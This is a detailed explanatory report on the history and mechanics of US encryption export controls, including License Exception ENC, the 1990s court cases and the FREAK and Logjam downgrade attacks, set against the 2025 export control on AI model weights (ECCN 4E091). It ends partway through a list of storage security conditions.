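# US encryption export controls, License Exception ENC, and the attempt to control AI model weights

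## How encryption came under export control, and why the rules were relaxed by 2000

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the United States controlled its export under the same law as tanks and missiles. As banks and web browsers came to depend on it in the 1990s, the government relaxed those controls in stages, until most commercial products could be exported under a standing permission, License Exception ENC. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used the same body of rules to list the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. It never enforced that listing, and removed it in November 2026. Arguments over model weights often depend on what happened to encryption.

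### Licenses, lists and exceptions

An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer or set of buyers abroad. The State Department licenses weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which contain the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department licenses goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce agency that writes and enforces the EAR was the Bureau of Export Administration in the 1990s and has been called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) since April 2002.

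Most exports under the EAR need no license. To find out whether one is needed, an exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Encryption software is 5D002, in which the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, the D for software, and the remaining digits for the particular entry. Encryption hardware is 5A002, and encryption technology, the know-how to develop or make such products, is 5E002. Whether the export needs a license depends on the reasons for control given in the entry, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If it does, the exporter checks for a license exception, a standing permission to export without applying for a license if certain conditions are met. If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a license and waits for a decision.

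Emailing software to someone in another country is an export, and under the encryption rules of the 1990s, posting it on an open website could be one too. When a company releases controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States, even in conversation, the EAR treat this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". This rule applied to foreign programmers working on encryption for American firms until January 2000, when they stopped needing a license, according to USIA (2000), which relayed the Commerce announcement.

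The EAR does not normally cover published software and technology, meaning anything available to the public without restriction, such as a textbook or a freely downloadable program. This is partly because the First Amendment protects speech and partly because controlling what everybody already has is of little use. For years the government refused to apply this exclusion to encryption software.

### Encryption as a munition

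Encryption was listed in Category XIII(b) of the Munitions List, and the State Department decided license applications with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. The NSA had an interest in limiting exports because stronger encryption abroad would reduce how much it could read.

By the early 1990s this had become awkward for software companies, which wanted to sell the same word processor or email program everywhere. In 1992 their trade group, the Software Publishers Association, reached an agreement with the government. Mass-market software that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with keys of at most 40 bits would get a quick review and then move to Commerce's lighter rules. Some companies therefore made two versions of a product. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to most foreigners.

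The difference is larger than it looks, because each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A 40-bit key is one of 2^40, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key, the length used in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which was then the US government's own civilian standard, is one of 2^56, which is 2^16 or 65,536 times as many. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, showed what that meant in practice. It built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried roughly 90 billion keys a second, and found a DES key in 56 hours after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. The same speed gives these times for the key lengths that mattered in the rules:

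| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | about 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | more than 10^20 years |

So a 40-bit product protected its user against a nosy colleague and hardly at all against a government.

Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading despite the controls. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with 128-bit keys. Others posted it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting a munition without a license. They dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason, so no court ever decided whether the posting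 was an illegal export. MIT Press had printed PGP's entire source code as a book in 1995. The book could be exported lawfully, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into a working program.

### Key recovery and the move to Commerce

The Clinton administration wanted encryption that was strong against everyone except the police and the intelligence agencies. Its first attempt was the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip for telephones. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Few people bought it. The second attempt, "key recovery", let private companies hold the spare keys and offered export permission as an incentive to adopt the system.

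On November 15, 1996, President Bill Clinton issued Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, which set the terms on which the Commerce Department would control non-military encryption. A memorandum of the same day moved these items from the Munitions List to Commerce's control. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put both into effect on December 30.

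Encryption remained tightly controlled in most respects after it left the Munitions List. Exporters of controlled encryption still needed a license for every country except Canada, and the Justice Department gained a role in reviewing applications. The government also denied them three ways of avoiding controls that were available to exporters of other civilian goods. Companies could normally argue that a control was pointless because foreigners sold an equivalent product. Clinton barred that argument for encryption, on the ground that exports could do harm even where comparable products existed abroad and that the evidence was classified. The EAR also normally excluded foreign products with only a small share of American content, as well as published software, but neither exclusion applied to controlled encryption.

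The bureau justified the last point by saying that it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" to encrypt, regardless of any ideas the code might also convey. As a result, a printed book of encryption source code was outside the rules, but the same code on a diskette needed a license. The bureau recognized that this distinction was weak and reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read.

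As a concession, companies could export 56-bit products for two years, until December 31, 1998, under a new License Exception KMI (for "key management infrastructure") if they promised to build or market recoverable products. The bureau called a product recoverable if officials with legal authority could get the readable text without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Each company had to submit a business and marketing plan and meet its milestones to have the permission renewed every six months. Forty-bit mass-market software could get through a one-time review in seven days. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that the approach would set up a worldwide surveillance mechanism without privacy safeguards. It also warned that international communications would stay vulnerable because the leading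 American products still had to meet export limits.

Exporters disliked it for more mundane reasons. Forty-five commenters wrote in, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) describes their complaints. Licenses took longer at Commerce than they had at State. Adding one country to a license for thirty required a new application, where State had accepted a letter. Many found the key-recovery criteria too bureaucratic and legalistic to serve the government's goals. The bureau estimated that a marketing plan took 40 hours to prepare and each progress report eight.

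### The relaxations of 1998 and 2000

That document, a rule dated September 22, 1998, also made the first major relaxation of the controls. It let sellers export general-purpose encryption of any key length to banks and other financial institutions in 45 listed countries after a one-time review, without a key-recovery plan. The institutions could use the products to secure their own business and their dealings with customers, but customers could not use them to communicate with one another.

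Six days earlier Vice President Al Gore had announced a wider package, which, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls On Computer Encryption Technology* (1998), he described as one more step in a delicate balancing act. The resulting rule appeared in the Federal Register (1998) on December 31, 1998, and it is this rule, rather than the better-known one of January 2000, that created License Exception ENC, as a new section 740.17 of the EAR. After a technical review, the new exception covered:

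- products with keys up to 56 bits, to all destinations except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria;
- encryption of any key length to the foreign subsidiaries of US companies for internal use, outside the same seven countries;
- encryption of any key length to banks, insurers, health organizations and online merchants in listed countries, with restrictions on use for some of them.

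The rule still excluded chips and programmers' toolkits, except for shipments to US subsidiaries, because foreign companies could build them into their own products. It also abolished the key-recovery commitment plans and the six-monthly reviews. The two-year permission for 56-bit exports would have expired that day.

In the same month the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of mostly Western states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to stop controlling mass-market products with keys up to 64 bits and other encryption items with keys up to 56 bits. The White House announced a broader relaxation on September 16, 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on January 14. Key length largely ceased to matter. After review, companies could export any encryption product to any individual or business outside the seven countries. They could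 also sell "retail" products, which the bureau identified by how widely they sold, through what channels, and how much support they needed, to foreign governments. They still needed a license to sell other products to those governments. If the bureau had not answered 30 days after receiving a complete review request, the company could generally start shipping to non-government customers.

Under the rule's separate provision for open-source software, anyone could export publicly available source code without review if they sent the bureau a copy or an internet address by the time of export and charged no fee or royalty for commercial products built on it. Code that carried such a fee got similar treatment under ENC. Posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country. Programmers had wanted this since PGP, and two programmers and a law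 professor had sued for it.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed at the back, and the department did not object. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same code. In a letter of June 13, 1995, the State Department (1995) confirmed that the disk was a defense article. Karn sued. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) treated the dispute as one that should not have come to court. He dismissed the statutory claims and ruled for the government on the constitutional ones. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because control had moved to the Commerce Department, and it did not decide whether the rules violated the First Amendment.

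Daniel Bernstein had more success in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and in June 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it in an online discussion group. The department told him the program was a defense item. Bernstein sued in February 1995, and in April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused to dismiss the case, holding that source code is speech. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she was the first judge to treat code as speech for First Amendment purposes. That December she ruled that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In August 1997 she ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's rules.

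On May 6, 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules made scientists get a license before publishing, gave officials boundless discretion, and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. Patel's injunction was already on hold pending the appeal, and the Commerce Department promptly told exporters that the rules still applied. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999), so it has no force as precedent, although it is the opinion people usually have in mind when they say that Bernstein won. The rehearing never took place. After the January 2000 rule, both sides recommended sending the case back to Patel (filings listed by Bernstein, *Bernstein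 v. United States*), and the Ninth Circuit did so on April 11.

Accounts differ on how Bernstein's case ended. He challenged the new rules in 2002, and according to the Clearinghouse, Patel ruled against him for lack of standing on July 8, 2003. Brockmeier (2003), in *Bernstein wins, sort of*, dates the ruling on the Commerce Department to July 28 and adds that Patel dismissed the claims against the State Department that October. The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* also gives July 28, which is probably right. Bernstein's own site, cr.yp.to, attributes the dismissal to "ripeness". The two doctrines overlap, and here both rested on the fact that Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer had promised not to enforce several parts of the rules against work like his. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*,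 acknowledged that Patel had dismissed the case without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional, and that he could return to court if the government ever moved against him.

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to put encryption source code on the internet (Fromer, 2001, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*). A district court ruled for the government, finding source code not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. On April 4, 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*, with Chief Judge Boyce Martin writing that the First Amendment protects source code. The court did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Junger could still challenge them after the January amendments.

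Junger was the only one of the three cases to leave a standing appellate holding that source code is protected speech. None left a standing appellate holding that encryption export controls were unconstitutional. The dispute over whether such a holding could apply to model weights came later.

### Why the government gave way

The litigation explains less of the relaxation than its fame suggests. The bank rule and License Exception ENC both came before the government lost in any appeals court, and the one injunction against the Commerce rules was on hold when the White House announced its new policy in September 1999. The case that the litigation influenced policy is much stronger for the open-source provision, which removed most of what Bernstein and Junger were complaining about and came in time for the government to avoid a ruling from the larger Ninth Circuit panel. The bureau said the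 provision was meant to take account of the open-source approach to developing software, and it may have been motivated by both this and the litigation.

The role of commercial pressure is better documented. In his 1996 memorandum (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), Clinton cited the encryption market's importance to US economic interests as one reason for moving control to the Commerce Department. In its January 2000 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration responded to companies worried that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members, and promised that American exporters would not be left at a disadvantage. By 1999, a bill to lift most of the controls also had more than 250 sponsors in the House, a majority. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee estimated lost sales of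 at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but found no good way to measure them. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them, starting by making 56-bit DES easy to export.

The companies' best argument was that foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University, counted 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers. The survey is good evidence that the controls could not keep strong encryption from foreigners who looked for it, but weaker evidence that the controls had no effect, since it counted products rather than users and most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser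 or email program. One author also worked for Network Associates, which by then owned PGP and had an obvious interest in the result. The government ruled out the foreign-availability argument in 1996 and never officially accepted it. But the administration probably would not have given up its limits on key length if it had still believed that they determined what the rest of the world could use.

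The failure of key recovery is the most convincing explanation for the timing of the 1998 changes, and the evidence is in the rules. In 1996 the administration offered to allow 56-bit exports if industry built a system of spare keys, and gave it two years to do so. By September 1998 it was exempting banks from that condition, and on the last day of the two years it stopped asking companies for their plans to build the system. Letting the 56-bit permission lapse would have punished exporters for the lack of a system that few customers wanted. Allowing 56-bit exports was also a smaller concession by then, because in July the EFF had broken DES, a 56-bit cipher, with a machine that any intelligence agency could afford.

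The NSA's view of these changes is the hardest part to establish, because Clinton's order treated the relevant facts as classified. The agency may have concluded that it could accept strong commercial encryption, or it may have lost the argument. The White House's new policy kept some oversight through three principles: a technical review before sale, reports after export, and a chance to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. From the first two, officials learned which products were in circulation and where many of them went. Notification served the same purpose for open-source code, and the government was still defending it in court in 2002, when Anthony Coppolino of the Justice Department cited a foreign-intelligence interest in knowing what encryption was being released.

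## How License Exception ENC works, from 2000 to today

The January 2000 rule made strong encryption easy to export but left it on the Commerce Control List. A company still needs a license to export a listed encryption product to any country except Canada, unless an exception applies. This requirement is in Section 742.15 of the EAR, which still cites President Clinton's 1996 order and memorandum for the principle that the government controls encryption software because of what it does.

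License Exception ENC covers most encryption exports. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, no level of encryption is "unexportable" under the exception, and most products can go to most destinations once the exporter has met the classification and reporting requirements. The government learns through these requirements what companies are selling and, for the more sensitive products, who is buying.

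### What the control list covers

Encryption has its own part of the list, Category 5 Part 2. The main hardware entry is 5A002.a, and 5D002 covers the equivalent software. A product belongs there only if it meets several conditions.

To fall under the encryption controls, a product must use encryption to keep data confidential. The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes products that use cryptography only to check a password, sign a document or prevent illegal copying.

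Its keys must also exceed a certain length. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length* puts the threshold at 56 bits for symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. For public-key systems, which use two related keys, the threshold is 512 bits for RSA and ordinary Diffie-Hellman and 112 bits for elliptic-curve versions. Public-key systems need longer keys for the same protection because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every key. A 56-bit key, the export limit for most customers at the end of 1998, is now the longest symmetric key the entry does not cover. AES, the standard modern cipher, has keys of at least 128 bits, so practically all current encryption exceeds the threshold.

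The product's main purpose must also be information security, communications, networking, or computing and data storage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *5A002 a.1-a.5* gives examples. A chat app falls under the entry, but a car shop's app for messages between mechanics and customers does not. A vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda is also outside the entry, because its purpose is to sell drinks. This condition began in June 2010 as Note 4 to Category 5 Part 2. The bureau's *Identifying Encryption Items* explains that the note released many products in which encryption was ancillary. A later revision wrote the condition into 5A002.a itself.

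The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Decontrol* lists the entry's exclusions, which include many smart cards, equipment designed only for banking, and routers that use standard encryption only for their own administration. Products not covered anywhere on the control list are classed as "EAR99" and need no license for most exports.

### Mass-market products and published code

Note 3 to Category 5 Part 2 moves mass-market products to a less restrictive entry on the control list. To decide whether a product qualifies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers how many units the company sells, the price, the sales channels, the typical customer and the skill needed to use it. BIS's *Mass market (Section 740.17)* adds that a product sold only to businesses can qualify. A component of an existing mass-market product can also qualify if the component's main function is not security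 and it does not change the product's encryption.

Hardware that qualifies for mass-market treatment moves from 5A002 to 5A992.c, and software from 5D002 to 5D992.c. The two reasons for control that require a license almost everywhere, "encryption items" and "national security", then no longer apply. Only the anti-terrorism controls remain, so the product can go to most countries without a license or an exception. Eligibility does not depend on the strength of the cipher. AES-256 gets the lightest treatment in a phone but not in a telephone company's main router. Key length counted until June 2002, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) opened mass-market treatment to products with keys longer than 64 bits, after a 30-day review.

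As the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* summarizes the rule, encryption source code is not subject to the EAR if it is publicly available and either uses standard, public cryptography or the government has been notified of it by email. "Non-standard" roughly means that the cipher is secret or proprietary. If the source code meets these conditions, the compiled program is also outside the EAR. A free mass-market app can be outside the EAR even if its source code is private, but only after the company has classified it and filed any required report.

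### Section 740.17, paragraph by paragraph

These details of License Exception ENC come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* as it stood in February 2025. Many of the exception's terms are less strict for buyers in the countries listed in Supplement No. 3 to part 740, which the table calls allied countries. These are close US allies, mostly in Europe but also elsewhere, such as Japan.

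| Paragraph | Main items or uses | What the exporter files | When exports can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Internal use by subsidiaries of US companies; development of new products by private companies headquartered in allied countries | Nothing | At once |
| (b)(1) | Products that (b)(2) and (b)(3) do not cover | A yearly report, except for most mass-market products | At once |
| (b)(2) | High-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code, network penetration tools, products customized for governments, code-breaking tools | A classification request, then sales reports every six months | On filing, for most items going to allied countries; otherwise usually after 30 days |
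| (b)(3) | Chips and encryption libraries outside the mass market, non-standard ciphers, digital forensics tools | A classification request; six-monthly sales reports only for forensics and advanced network-analysis tools | On filing, for allied countries; otherwise after 30 days |

Paragraph (a) also deals with the deemed-export problem of the 1990s. A US company can share encryption code and technology with its foreign employees, contractors and interns for internal work without first seeking government approval. Anything they build remains subject to the EAR and may need classification before sale.

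Under paragraph (b)(1), the company decides for itself which entry its product belongs to. By February 1 it sends a spreadsheet of the products it classified and exported in the previous calendar year. It lists each product only once, and if it has nothing new to list, it sends an email saying so. Resellers can rely on the manufacturer's classification.

For (b)(2) and (b)(3) products, the company answers a technical questionnaire. If BIS has not objected after 30 days, the company can begin exporting. BIS can pause the 30-day period to get more information, and it can ask the company technical questions at any time afterwards. A company that does not answer within 14 days risks losing the exception for that product, though it can ask for 14 more. The company needs to submit a new request if it changes the algorithm, but not for patches and new releases.

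The main remaining restriction is on exports to governments. Once the wait is over, exporters can send (b)(3) products to both government and private customers, but they need a license to send many (b)(2) products to governments outside the allied countries. For network equipment, this requirement applies only to "more sensitive" agencies, roughly those that handle defense, intelligence and similar national functions.

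The six-monthly sales reports under paragraph (e) give the name and address of each direct buyer or distributor, the item and the quantity. Exporters do not have to report sales to Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom, or free and anonymous downloads. If a foreign manufacturer outside the allied countries builds American encryption components into its own commercial products, the exporter must name the manufacturer and describe those products if it can.

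Exporters cannot use ENC to export to Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which cover embargoed countries and those the United States regards as sponsors of terrorism, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Nor can they use it to release source code or technology to nationals of those countries anywhere. Under paragraph (f), they also cannot use ENC for code-breaking and network-attack tools when they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tools on a computer system without its owner's permission.

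The classification requests and reports also go to the "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. Under Section 740.17, BIS makes the formal decision, but the coordinator reviews every filing. The NSA therefore still sees much of what it saw when it advised the State Department on licenses, although for most products it no longer sees anything before export.

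### Three exports worked through

**A consumer messaging app using AES-256** starts in 5D002 because it is for communication and its keys are far longer than 56 bits. Because anyone can get it from an app store, it qualifies under Note 3, and the company classifies it as 5D992.c under paragraph (b)(1). If it uses only standard cryptography, the company files nothing and can offer the app in most countries the same day. If the app is free, it is then no longer subject to the EAR. If the company had invented its own secret cipher, it would need to send BIS a classification request and wait 30 days before exporting to most countries outside the allied group.

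**A high-capacity router for a foreign government.** Suppose the router encrypts 10 gigabits of traffic a second with AES-256. Paragraph (b)(2) covers this kind of network equipment if it encrypts at least 250 megabits a second with keys longer than 80 bits, so the manufacturer must file a classification request. It can then ship to the German defense ministry immediately, because Germany is an allied country, and to a Brazilian city government after 30 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *When a license is required* confirms that a sale to the Brazilian defense ministry needs a license, because the ministry is a "more sensitive" buyer outside the allied countries. The bureau would decide the application case by case with other agencies. A manufacturer that expects many such sales can apply for an Encryption Licensing Arrangement, which allows unlimited quantities for four years but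 may require notice before each shipment. The manufacturer lists its sales under ENC in the six-monthly reports.

If a programmer posts the source code for an AES library in a public repository, the code is outside the EAR and the programmer does not have to notify anyone. If the library used a non-standard cipher, the programmer would have to email the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the Fort Meade coordinator a copy of the code or its internet address, and tell them if the address changed. A company that builds the library into a commercial product must classify the whole product as a new item, even though the library itself is outside the EAR, according to BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*. If the company instead wrote its own library and sold it only in compiled form, it would normally file a request under (b)(3). Unpublished source code would come under the stricter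 terms of (b)(2).

### The simplifications of 2010, 2016 and 2021

For most products in the 2000s, a company filed a review request, waited 30 days and, under ENC, reported its sales twice a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this routine for less sensitive products with *Encryption Export Controls*, a rule that took effect on June 25, 2010. The company registered once online, received a number and could export immediately, as long as it sent in a yearly list of the products it had classified. BIS likened the registration to a bulk license for everything the company made. According to *Welcome Revisions to the Encryption Export Control Regulations*, a summary of the rule by the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS expected the number of six-monthly sales reports to fall from about 400 a year to fewer than 100.

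BIS dropped the registration six years later but kept the yearly report, in the Federal Register rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016). The same rule moved the requirements for mass-market products into section 740.17 with those for other encryption, so exporters no longer had to consult two sections.

The latest large change came on March 29, 2021, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) ended the yearly report for most mass-market products and the email notice for most published source code. BIS estimated that 75% of self-classification submissions contained only mass-market products and that 80% of the products in them used standard cryptography. It multiplied these figures to forecast 60% fewer submissions.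 It also expected notices about published code to fall by 80%. BIS kept every filing requirement for non-standard cryptography and for products outside the mass market, which presumably interest the National Security Agency most.

BIS estimates the remaining burden for all its license exceptions together, so there is no official figure for encryption alone. PRIA's *Commerce Eases Export Rules with Simpler License Exception Reporting*, a summary of a more recent federal notice, puts the total at 43,081 hours a year for about 31,785 businesses, or less than an hour and a half each. Companies that need a license wait longer. In 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 license applications for goods and technology of every kind, and its *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average time of 62 days, about twice the standard wait for an ENC classification.

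### FREAK and Logjam

The 1990s limits on key length caused security problems long after the government had abandoned them. The designers of SSL, the protocol that protected web connections and later became TLS, had included "export-grade" options so that the weakened browsers sold abroad could connect to American servers. These options used 40-bit ciphers and public keys of at most 512 bits. Browsers no longer needed them after 2000, but many servers still accepted them.

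In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which Benjamin Beurdouche, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues described in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). An attacker who could intercept a connection, for example on public Wi-Fi, changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade RSA. The server replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug made several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accept it even though they had not requested it. The attacker could work out the private key in several hours on about $100 worth of rented computers, and then read or alter the traffic. Many servers kept the same weak key until they were restarted, so breaking one key could expose many connections.

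A University of Michigan team tried to connect to web servers across the internet using only export-grade RSA, and counted those that accepted. When the attack became public, 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as were 26.3% of all secure web servers. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable. Visitors were at risk only if their browser had the bug, so these shares overstate the danger to any one visitor.

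Logjam, disclosed that May, exploited a flaw in TLS itself rather than a browser bug. David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that an attacker could downgrade a connection to export-grade, 512-bit Diffie-Hellman because the server's signature did not cover the choice of cipher. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains accepted the export-grade option. Most of the work in breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on a large prime number that servers can share, and 82% of the vulnerable servers shared the same one. After a week of computation on that prime, the team could break a connection in about a minute.

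Browser makers fixed the FREAK bug and began rejecting 512-bit Diffie-Hellman keys. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, has no export-grade options. Both studies measured how many servers attackers could have exploited but did not establish how often they had done so. The export rules were only part of the cause, since server operators and software makers had been free to remove the weak options for 15 years.

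## ECCN 4E091, the January 2025 control on model weights, set against the encryption rules

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created ECCN 4E091 to control exports of AI model weights. The framework also contained much longer controls on the chips that developers use to train models. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply. The bureau never enforced the framework and formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists 4E091 among the provisions removed.

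### Why the bureau chose weights

To run a model, a user needs its architecture (the design of its calculations), supporting code, and the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a hostile government could often find or reverse engineer the architecture and code. But without the weights, the model's output would be meaningless, and producing new weights would take thousands of advanced chips running for months. Anyone who held the weights could also more easily remove the developer's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. And because weights are a computer file, one theft or diversion could put copies anywhere in the world, with no practical way to get them back.

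The bureau controlled where the weights were stored and who held them, but it did not restrict hosted access. A foreign customer could still use the most advanced American models through an app or an API, as long as the weights stayed on a server where the rules allowed them.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. The bureau called this threshold a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and offered to consider better measures if they appeared. It chose the threshold because companies already stored less heavily trained models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling those models would have been ineffective. President Clinton had barred the use of that argument against encryption controls in 1996. Government experts also expected the next generation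 of models, which would be above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

The entry's technical notes show how to count the operations, using a single layer of a neural network that connects I inputs to O outputs and so has N = I × O weights. Passing one piece of data forward through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working backward to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore requires 6N operations, and training on D pieces requires 6ND. In a language model the pieces are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. For a model with 700 billion weights and 24 trillion tokens, the total is:

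6 × (7 × 10^11) × (2.4 × 10^13) = 1.008 × 10^26 operations

This model is just over the threshold. With 23 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 9.7 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would not have needed a license under this entry to export it. Fine-tuning and other later training also counted, so another 5 × 10^24 operations would have put the smaller run over the threshold.

Developers could not stay below the threshold by using one closed model to generate training data for another. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations spent training it counted too. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished data from a closed model trained with 7 × 10^25,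 would count as at least 1.2 × 10^26.

### Published weights and the adjusting threshold

The entry excluded published weights under the same section of the EAR that excludes published technology generally, an exclusion the government had refused to apply to encryption software in the 1990s. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied it to weights partly because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also said that open weights let small research groups study safety and let small companies build products, such as translation tools, that the large developers had not built. The bureau concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

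Companies often adapt an open-weight model and keep the result private. Note 1 to the entry exempted these derivatives unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The 25% most naturally refers to the original model's training. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. Another company could add 2 × 10^25, reach 10^26 exactly, and still be exempt. If it added 3 × 10^25, it would lose the exemption and need a license to export the result. For an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the allowance would rise to 5 × 10^25. (The rule's preamble gives the fixed allowance as 2 × 10^25, but the figure in the entry is the operative one.)

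Note 2 raised the threshold as open-weight models improved. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would be exempt. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was available to download. Better training methods were not supposed to lower the threshold once it had risen.

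A company could apply Note 2 itself if the bureau had published guidance, or if the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested models, and the Department of Energy had issued a technical opinion. Otherwise it could ask the bureau for a classification. The preamble describes an exemption for closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the entry counted operations, so a developer with secret, more efficient methods could have built a stronger model than any open one and still qualified. The bureau acknowledged elsewhere in the rule that closed developers had such methods.

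### Licenses and License Exception AIA

Exporters needed a license to send 4E091 weights to any country, including Canada, which is exempt from the encryption license requirement. They also needed one to transfer the weights between companies within a foreign country. The licensing policy depended on a list of favored countries: the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bureau chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests.

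One passage of the preamble applies a presumption of denial to every license application for weights, but another gives favored destinations a presumption of approval. The second passage fits the regulation better. The regulation, which the AI policy archive AGORA reproduces in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applied the presumption of denial only when the end user or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the favored countries.

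Most exports to favored companies would not have needed a license application, because the bureau created License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) at the same time. It was the only license exception available for 4E091. According to the government's online copy of the regulation, the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, a company could receive weights if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a favored country. The company could be located anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China. An American developer could therefore keep weights in its own data center in Brazil.

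The storage facility had to meet three sets of security conditions, even in a favored country. AGORA gives them in full:

- Paragraph 14 required security at the level the US government calls FedRAMP High, which it uses for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The paragraph also banned windows in the server core and required either roving guards or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response.
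- Paragraph 15 required the company to store weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data, and to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that could reach the weights.
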